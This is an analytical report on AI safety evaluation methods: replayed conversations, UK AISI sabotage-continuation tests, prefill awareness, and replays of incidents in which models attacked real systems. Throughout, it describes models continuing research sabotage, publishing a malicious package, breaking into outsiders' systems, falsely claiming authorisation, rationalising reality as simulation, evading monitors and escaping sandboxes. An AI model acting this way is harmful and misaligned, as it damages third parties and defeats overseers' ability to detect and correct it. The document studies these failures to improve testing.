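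Because the data are public, Sheahan and Carroll could also compare models from four companies. They replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with each of 15 models and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that holds long artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For those 11, the replay ranking and the Petri ranking had a correlation of 0.97.

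Models' scores on single responses to old chats correlate almost perfectly with their scores under long and hostile questioning, but Sheahan and Carroll interpret this cautiously. Both scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. If newer models generally do better on both, that alone would also produce much of the correlation. The result supports using short replays to rank models by overall quality, but gives little reason to trust them to predict rare and serious misbehaviour.

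### Misbehaviour too rare to sample

OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain one case on average, but more than a third of such replays would contain none. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

New kinds of misbehaviour need to be even more common, because someone first has to notice them. Williams and colleagues found none in an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If the audit catches everything that occurs at least ten times, and there are no more than ten new kinds to find, it is unlikely that any is more common than about one in 35,000. A misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 3,000 times a day in a service that produced 100 million responses a day.

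The evidence that the audit would catch a new misbehaviour is also thin. It consists of one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which the audit found in a simulation run after the fact.

Testers can estimate the rates of rarer misbehaviour by sampling more of the conversations where it is likely and correcting for this afterwards. If they sample a risky type of conversation 100 times as often as it really occurs, each failure in it counts as a hundredth of a case. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of the method. It wouldn't help with a failure that depends on a new ability or tool if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

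## Models asked to continue another agent's sabotage

When misbehaviour is too rare to appear in any practical sample of real conversations, a tester can write the beginning of an example and see whether a model continues it. The UK's AI Security Institute has done this for research sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the concern that a model working as a research assistant inside a leading AI company might undermine AI safety research, which would increase the risk from both current and future models.

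### Two tests of the same models

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, UK AISI, April 2026) reports two tests of four Anthropic models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

The unprompted test uses full runs, in which the model works inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and has to complete a whole research task without human help. No one asks it to sabotage the work, but it has opportunities to do so. The 297 scenarios differ in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the research threatens the model's own continued operation. A grading model then looks for sabotage in the records of the runs, and people review its findings.

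The continuation test starts from a borrowed prefix:

1. A separate model generates realistic records of an agent that has begun to sabotage its research task.
2. The testers cut these records at various points.
3. The tested model receives a shortened record as the history of its own task and continues from there.
4. Graders decide whether it brings up and corrects the earlier sabotage or actively continues it.

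No model sabotaged anything in the unprompted test. The grading model flagged a few runs, but the reviewers judged these to be grading errors. If the institute ran each scenario once, 297 runs without sabotage would still be compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 1% in scenarios like these. More such runs would lower that limit but wouldn't show how the models behave in situations the scenarios leave out.

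In the continuation test, three of the four models sometimes continued the sabotage. The institute has since tested newer models and retested some of the old ones. Its later results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (June 2026) and *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026).

| Model | Actively continued, April | Actively continued, July |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | Not reported |
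| Opus 4.6 | 3% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Not tested | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | Not tested | 0.1% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. The rate fell further to about 2% in June, but by then the institute was testing the released version and had made its scenarios more realistic, so the drop could come from the model, the test or both.

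Opus 4.7, by contrast, continued the sabotage slightly more often in the more realistic version of the test, in 0.8% of cases rather than none. Kirk and colleagues had noticed that the pre-release model was unusually likely to remark, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Models rarely made such remarks in the more realistic version. Suspicion may therefore have contributed to the original zero, although the rise is small and the model had also changed.

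Mythos 5 has by far the highest rate of continuing the sabotage, and Opus 5 has the lowest of the models in the July comparison, with two cases in 1,482. There may be no comparable figure for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic didn't give the institute access to that model before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The models also differed in how openly they continued the sabotage. In April, when the history it was given contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its own reasoning didn't match its output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. A tester who graded only the output could miss many of Mythos Preview's continuations.

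### The chance of starting and the chance of carrying on

The two tests estimate different parts of the risk. Sabotage can go ahead because the model starts it and carries on, or because the model receives a run in which something else has started it. Roughly,

rate of continued sabotage = s × c₁ + b × c₂

- s is the chance that the model starts sabotage in a run.
- c₁ is the chance that it carries on after its own start.
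- b is the chance that the model receives a run in which sabotage has already begun for some other reason.
- c₂ is the chance that it carries on from there.

The unprompted test looks for s. The continuation test sets b to 1 and measures c₂.

For example, suppose that Mythos 5 never starts sabotage itself, and that sabotage is already under way in one of every 10,000 runs it takes over. It would then continue sabotage in about 14 runs in a million (0.0001 × 0.136). The published rate of 13.6% is 10,000 times as high because every test began with sabotage already under way.

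Retellings of the result can easily drop this condition. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the risk of Mythos 5 undermining safety research at roughly seven times that of earlier versions. That ratio matches the 14% and 2% in the June card, but those figures apply only to runs where the sabotage has already begun. In the unprompted test, neither model compromised any research.

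The continuation test also doesn't measure c₁. A model that starts sabotage on its own must be in a situation that inclines it to sabotage, whereas testers choose situations from another agent's sabotage without knowing what would tempt the model being tested. Anthropic has seen a similar selection effect in coding, where models were more likely to act destructively when continuing their own earlier destructive runs. Opus 5 might therefore continue sabotage it started itself far more than 0.1% of the time.

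### Where a bad start can come from

The continuation rate matters because a run can start badly even when the model has no harmful goal. The institute's statement in the June card lists several ways this can happen. A model may misjudge the purpose of an ambiguous request and discover the mistake only later. A minor improper action may grow into a serious one, or a particular context may change how the model behaves. A single misaligned agent could also spread its behaviour through the text it passes to other agents, and attackers already write the opening of a model's reply to get it to comply with harmful requests.

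Agents can continue bad behavior that another agent started. In the goal-drift experiments, several models that kept to their goal when working alone continued the drift when they took over a weaker model's run. In the institute's July incident, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

If each model had one bad start in 1,000 runs, Mythos 5 would continue the sabotage in about 136 runs per million and Opus 5 in about one, provided that real bad starts resemble the generated ones. Anthropic was "disappointed" by Mythos Preview's result but considers it "a fairly narrow weakness", because the model was harder to push into other kinds of misuse this way and rarely did anything on its own that could compromise research.

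It is still unclear whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it elsewhere. The July incident is weak evidence that they are, because Mythos 5, the model with the highest continuation rate, took most of the unsanctioned actions. But those actions weren't research sabotage, and they amount to little more than a single case.

### Whether models recognise inserted text

If a model can tell that someone else wrote its history, its response may not show how it would act after starting the sabotage itself. A prefill is text that a tester inserts as though the model had written it, and prefill awareness is the ability to distinguish such text from the model's own output. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have this ability.

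The researchers measure detection and resistance. A model detects a prefill if it correctly answers "not me" when asked who wrote the text. It resists a prefill if it moves away from the position in the text, whether or not it mentions the text.

Their main benchmark uses trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee. If a model refuses to continue a speech about taking over the world, it may simply object to the content, whoever wrote it. Trivial preferences mostly avoid this problem. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions with the help of GPT-5, asked each in seven wordings, and kept those on which the tested model gave the same answer every time. They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice, in one of three places:

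- in the model's reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence
- at the start of its answer, also cut off
- as a complete earlier reply, followed by a request for a final answer

In these tests, the model itself had written the inserted text on request. When the text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of insertions in its reasoning, 35% at the start of its answer and 9% in an earlier reply. It never mistook its own unaltered text for an insertion. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost no insertions.

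Insertions in earlier replies are the closest match to a sabotage test, and Opus 4.5 was worst at detecting them. But these figures are for a quick yes-or-no answer. Under the most favourable questioning, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning, though its explanations show that this rate was partly an artefact of the test. The testers couldn't write into its hidden reasoning, so they put a visible block of reasoning in the reply, which was itself a sign of tampering because Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a block for a casual question.

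Opus 4.5 resisted 49% of the insertions in its reasoning, and in about half of those cases it did not detect the insertion. The published figures imply that it resisted roughly two-thirds of the insertions it detected and just under 40% of the others. Detection may not have caused that difference, because the researchers asked the model who wrote the text only after it had replied. If its reply contradicted the inserted reasoning, that contradiction could have helped it detect the insertion.

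Detection also depends more on whether the wording is unfamiliar to Opus 4.5, while resistance depends more on whether the model disagrees with the text. When another model rephrased the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, while resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against Opus 4.5's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold and the odds of detection less than twofold.

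The same held for 331 questions on serious topics, including ethics and statements such as wanting more power. Opus 4.5's resistance to text inserted into its reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its detection score, which averages its accuracy on inserted and genuine text, fell from 67% to 53%. Guessing would score 50%. When it objected, it called the question leading or treated the inserted text as its own mistake, and it almost never suggested that someone else had written the text.

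### Replaced turns and whole agent runs

The preference benchmark gives each model its own set of questions, so it doesn't allow exact comparisons between models. To make such comparisons, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another source. They gave all 14 tested models the same 2,772 items.

When asked how likely it was that a given turn had been replaced, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 66% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 36%, which is worse than guessing. The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so this measures how well they detect a turn that doesn't fit, not whether they recognise their own writing.

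When the researchers only asked the models to continue these conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. The models also continued about as often whether or not a turn had been replaced. Continuation tests seldom include questions about who wrote the earlier turns, so these results are probably a better guide to what models say in such tests than the results of direct questioning.

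The researchers showed six models records of harmless agent work and chats, some by the tested model and some by others, and asked who had written them. Accuracy depended heavily on the setting and wording. On coding tasks, Opus 4.6 scored from 53% to 86% across four versions of the question, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 scored up to 74% on ordinary chats but no more than 58% on coding. When the question didn't mention that text might have been inserted, nearly every model did little better than guessing.

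Some of the apparent recognition came from clues unrelated to authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. The testing software had also tagged messages written by GPT-5.2. The tags didn't appear in the software's viewer, but Opus 4.5 could see them and sometimes cited them as evidence. Removing them changed Opus 4.5's answers in the chats by 24 percentage points.

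### The missing control for severe misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues also ran a continuation test separate from the institute's sabotage test. They took 500 artificial records of agents doing something seriously wrong and cut each one just before a late harmful step. The test is a snapshot because they scored only a single output.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the sabotage in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 76% for Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Far fewer replies pointed out what had gone wrong. Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models in fewer than 10%. A model that stops without telling anyone leaves the earlier damage in place, so a low continuation rate by itself is only partly reassuring.

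When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 afterwards who had written the earlier messages, it answered "not me" in 88% of cases. They had no control for comparison, which would have required records of equally severe misbehaviour by Opus 4.5 itself, and those are hard to obtain. The result therefore can't show whether Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion or disowns any record in which it appears to do something terrible. If it answered "not me" just as often about its own misbehaviour, its answers would contain no information about authorship.

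The results for harmless work make this a realistic concern. Opus 4.6 classified almost every coding run by other models as not its own, but it did the same for most of its own successful runs.

### How recognition could make a model look safer

Suppose a model recognises 80% of borrowed runs as another agent's work and always stops when it does, but continues the sabotage in 5% of the runs it takes for its own. The continuation test would give a rate of 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. If the model had started the sabotage itself, there would be no foreign text to notice, so it would continue 5% of the time, five times the rate in the test.

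Wang and colleagues recount an earlier Anthropic finding that makes this more plausible. Once Claude Opus 4 believed it had started trying to copy itself out of its developer's control, it would generally continue. Anthropic interpreted this as the model deferring too much to its past self. Such a model would look much safer in a test where it realised that another agent had taken the earlier actions.

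There are also reasons to think the distortion is modest in the institute's test. Kirk and colleagues found low prefill awareness in all four of their models. On serious questions, Opus 4.5 resisted most inserted text without showing any sign of recognising it as inserted. A misaligned model would also find it hard to pass consistently, because it would have to tell borrowed runs from its own every time and object only to the borrowed ones.

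Recognition is also less of a problem when testers are studying how a model handles work inherited from another agent. The model would have the same chance to notice unfamiliar writing in real use, so stopping for that reason would be a safeguard. Recognition distorts the result mainly when testers want to know what the model would do after its own mistake.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nothing real is at stake. In a simulated retail business described in Anthropic's June card, Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. All the models in the institute's tests could tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so their continuation rates might be too high or too low.

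Testers can make borrowed histories harder to recognise. When the text inserted in the preference benchmark imitated five of Opus 4.5's real answers, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for text inserted in its reasoning, and to zero for text in the other two places. Testers could also find stray tags by checking the exact text the model receives. The control for severe misbehaviour is harder to provide because it requires real records of the tested model's own serious wrongdoing.

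## Real incidents replayed from points inside the run

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The exercises accidentally produced records of real incidents, which researchers could later use to put a model back at almost any point in its own run, change one detail and see what it did next.

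The most serious incident is a run of 1,881 actions by Mythos 5. The model reached the real internet at about action 30. By about action 70, it had decided to solve the exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to get into a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation. The harm could have been much worse if other machines had installed the package.

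Throughout the run, Mythos 5 mostly wrote that the internet was simulated. In the first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, Anthropic largely took such statements at face value. By September, Anthropic had changed its view because of the replays. It now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let the model continue the task.

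### Evidence judged alone and in context

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run one at a time, with nothing before them, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them to be probably real. During the run itself, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. (Three out of 1,881 actions would be 0.2%, so the percentage probably refers to about 270 results.)

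The 79% comes from a direct question, whereas the 1% counts only unprompted remarks in the model's reasoning, so it could miss cases where the model would have answered "real" if asked. Such cases explain only part of the gap. The reasoning didn't address whether the results were real in 27% of cases and described them as simulated in another 72%. Even if the model would have answered "real" in all of that 27%, the figure would rise from 1% to only 28%.

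The same comparison is much weaker for the second incident, which involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence to be real. During the run, the model judged 31% to be real, called 24% ambiguous and took no position on another 7%. If it had called all of those real when asked directly, the total would be 62%, and the gap would almost disappear. These figures also come only from the part of the run in which the model was testing whether the internet was real, so it had more reason to comment.

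The isolated copies also hadn't seen the instructions that ruled out internet access. Suppose those instructions make a real connection only 1% likely, and each tool result is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Someone who starts at 50% and sees a single result would think it 75% likely to be real. For someone who has read the instructions, the first result raises the chance to only 3%. Five independent results would raise it to 71%, and ten to 99.8%. Results from one environment aren't independent, because a good replica would produce all of them, so the rise should be slower. Still, the instructions can justify doubt much more easily early in the run than after hundreds of results.

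Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the PyPI plan, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. This decline is better evidence of bias than the contrast between 79% and 1% because the model answered a direct question at every point.

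The answers also changed abruptly when the software compacted the history. The share fell to almost nothing after the first compaction, at about action 870, and jumped to about 40% after the second, at about action 1,690. Snapshots taken shortly before and after the second compaction would have given very different results for the same run.

Asking the model what it believes has other problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

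A judge with less context can be more accurate. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that checks records of agents' work for misconduct, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning. Without that reasoning, which had convinced it that the environment was fake, it flagged about 50%. The isolated copies also judged the situation more accurately than the model did during the run. But a tester who used their answers as snapshots to predict the run would have wrongly expected Mythos 5 to recognise the real internet when it got there.

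### Stronger evidence and the next action

Replays that kept the full record came much closer to what had happened. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 58, when it was exploring its surroundings and hadn't yet done anything harmful, and at action 67, just before it committed to the PyPI plan. Each replay lasted five turns, and another Claude model invented the tool results. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of replays from action 58 and about 45% from action 67. When Anthropic replayed the stretch in which the research model had tested the internet, the model again wrongly concluded, 75% of the time, that it was in a simulation.

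The researchers then edited the evidence just before each restart. When the evidence at action 67 included signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The share of replays in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A tester who scored only the model's stated belief would have thought that better evidence nearly solved the problem.

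Mythos 5 did change its behaviour when a one-line network message stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never continued with the original upload, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

Anthropic points out that its edits and invented tool results can't reproduce the original environment perfectly. It also warns that a model in a replay may just be continuing harmful behaviour already in the record. That can't explain the results of the replays from action 58, which began before the harm, but it could well affect those from later points.

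The researchers also chose the restart points knowing what had happened next, so the rates apply only to a few dangerous moments that most runs never reach. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records in which it thought a model could have got online, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. For the three-factor product, the replays show that the chance of a bad step was high once Mythos 5 was in position, but the chance of getting there was probably tiny. The first search missed some records with internet access, so the fourth incident was found only later. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

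Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also from METR, assesses a different document and was written without the access this agreement provides.

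### Reminders and momentum

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it was already going. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message close to the harmful actions, reminding the model that only systems named in its task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the point where the replay began:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
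|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The pattern fits the laboratory evidence that models copy patterns in their own history. But the reminder also gets further from the end of the context with each turn, and distance alone might weaken its effect. A version with three harmless turns after the reminder could separate the two explanations.

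The chance that an early reminder works is probably much higher than the 40% figure. The turns after the reminder seem to come from the original record, which had no reminder, so in the edited context the model appears to have ignored the instruction three times. In a live run, it would usually have stopped at the first opportunity and never reached that state.

The same figures give a rough estimate for a live run. If 10% of runs continue immediately after the reminder, and the later rates apply to those that continue, the share still going after four opportunities is

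0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.60 = 1.5%

This is probably too optimistic, because a model that ignores the first reminder is likely to be more prone to ignoring later ones. But it shows how misleading a snapshot can be when an edit makes the model's history less realistic, even though the model wrote nearly all of that history.

### A stop that rarely recurred

After its assigned target shut down, the research model went looking for it, wrongly decided that it had found a sealed replica of the whole internet, and attacked neighbouring systems that belonged to outsiders. At action 1,238, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

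When Anthropic restarted the model at the point where the evidence was clear and let it take up to 10 actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays, although a plain reading of the record suggests that it corrects itself at that point. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, so its decision to stop did depend on the evidence. It always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

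A 5.5% chance of stopping within 10 actions is compatible with very different full runs. If the model decides independently in each block of 10 actions, it has a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. It would probably stop eventually, but after doing a lot more damage. If instead its decisions are completely correlated, it either stops in the first block or never does, and the chance of stopping stays at 5.5% however long the run lasts.

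Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are closer to independent or strongly correlated. One reason to expect some correlation is that once the model has written that the internet is a replica, every later call includes that conclusion. In the original run, the model held to it for about 600 actions. Longer replays could help settle this. If about 43% of them had stopped after 100 actions, the decisions would look independent, while a figure still near 5.5% would suggest strong correlation.

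The model was much more likely to give up when its instructions offered a way to end the task. Anthropic added a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised that using it would carry no penalty. The model then gave up within four turns in every replay that began as the target shut down, and within 10 turns in 40% of replays that began during the later tests of whether the internet was real.

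A working exit might have prevented the fourth incident too. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times in all, but the exit command was broken. It went on to break into an outsider's machine. A snapshot with a working exit would have made the model look safer than it was in the faulty environment.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

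In the remaining incident, Opus 4.7 couldn't find the secret on its assigned target. It searched more widely, found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked its website. The model downloaded data about users and deleted an account. The same mistake occurred in four runs of the exercise.

Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers when Anthropic paused the record and asked. In 75%, it also claimed to have authorisation to use the system, usually reasoning that the organisers had arranged this with the company. But when the researchers asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

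The replays show how much depends on which detail the tester changes:

| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

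Adding more proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed it was. A notice about permission stopped most of the attacks, but a tester who tried only the added proof might have concluded that no change to the environment could stop them. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version, so the 2.1% is probably a single replay.

### UK AISI's replays of its own incident

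UK AISI ran similar replays of its July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a compacted summary of its work, just before it submitted the code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In one set of replays, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In another, it only answered questions about the situation.

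With about four additions, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. As in Anthropic's replays, evidence about the world had little effect, and an explicit statement worked much better, but not every time.

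Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in the others. Ending a snapshot with a question is therefore a poor substitute for letting the model act.

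The institute also found evidence of biased reasoning that was more direct than a change in stated belief. In 90% of its answers about the maintainer, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

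The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" to describe parts of the real world, and the researchers replaced these with neutral terms before running any replays. This made the context slightly less faithful to the incident, but it also ruled out those words as the explanation for the attacks, since Mythos 5 kept attacking without them.

### Newer models and simulated full runs

Both organisations wanted to know whether newer models would do the same. Anthropic first placed the newer models at the decisive points in the old records and sampled one turn. The earlier turns in these snapshots came from other models, and Anthropic warns that the snapshots don't reliably show how likely a model is to behave this way. It then ran each model from the start through simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. A model acting as an automated auditor invented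 the environment. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.

Järviniemi and colleagues used a similar method with 100 scenarios, but they started each one partway through a run, with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the exercise. Their strictest measure was whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

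| Model | Went ahead, from Mythos 5's record | Went ahead, from the research model's record | Severe harm, Anthropic's simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code, UK AISI's simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 77% | About 62% | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | About 20% | About 75% | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | Nearly 100% | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 15% | About 25% | 33% | 0.3% |

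Opus 5 never went ahead when replayed from Mythos 5's record, but almost always did from the research model's. Neither snapshot alone would have predicted its 31% rate in Anthropic's simulated runs. The scoring also matters. Mythos 5's rate is 77% here but was 45% in the earlier replays from the same point in the run, apparently because one figure counts going ahead on the next turn and the other counts actions outside the exercise.

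In all three incidents that Anthropic replayed, the model that had produced the record was among the least likely to back off from the recorded behavior. Seeing its own history may have caused this, but selection could also explain it. Each record exists because that model took the bad step at that point, so the point was likely to be one where the model was prone to that step.

Mythos 5 is by far the worst of the four models in both sets of simulated runs, but the rates for the newer models differ between the sets by a factor of 30 or more. Part of the reason is that Anthropic defines harm more broadly. In the institute's scenarios, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%, and the 27% is much closer to Anthropic's 39%. Anthropic's auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the company expects this to raise the rates it measures.

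Neither set gives a rate for real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 21% of its runs in the institute's real exercise. In the institute's simulated runs, the model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code 60% of the time. A higher rate would be expected because every simulated run starts after the legitimate approaches have failed, but the simulated scenarios also differ from the real exercise in many other ways.

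The mistake behind these incidents, treating real targets as fake, is also hard to test in a simulation. In every severely harmful run in Anthropic's exercises, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that attacks targets because it correctly recognises them as fake may behave well on the real internet, or it may mistake real targets for fake ones, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic therefore hesitates to generalise from these rates, although it is still concerned by them.

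The newer models may also have behaved better because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. In the institute's scenarios, the possibility of a test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the later Anthropic models' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

### Why tests before release gave no warning

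In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour in pre-release alignment tests as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. But in the simulated exercises built after the incidents, Mythos 5 caused severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8.

The earlier tests hadn't put Mythos 5 in a comparable state. Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It is now adding impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns and settings with several agents. But not all of the new scenarios would have singled out Mythos 5. In a set of coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. In a simplified copy of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face,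 no released Claude model carried out the attack.

The gap in the tests also affected which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure and leave the obstacle alone. The other version did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In 12 scenarios written after the incidents to provoke biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8.
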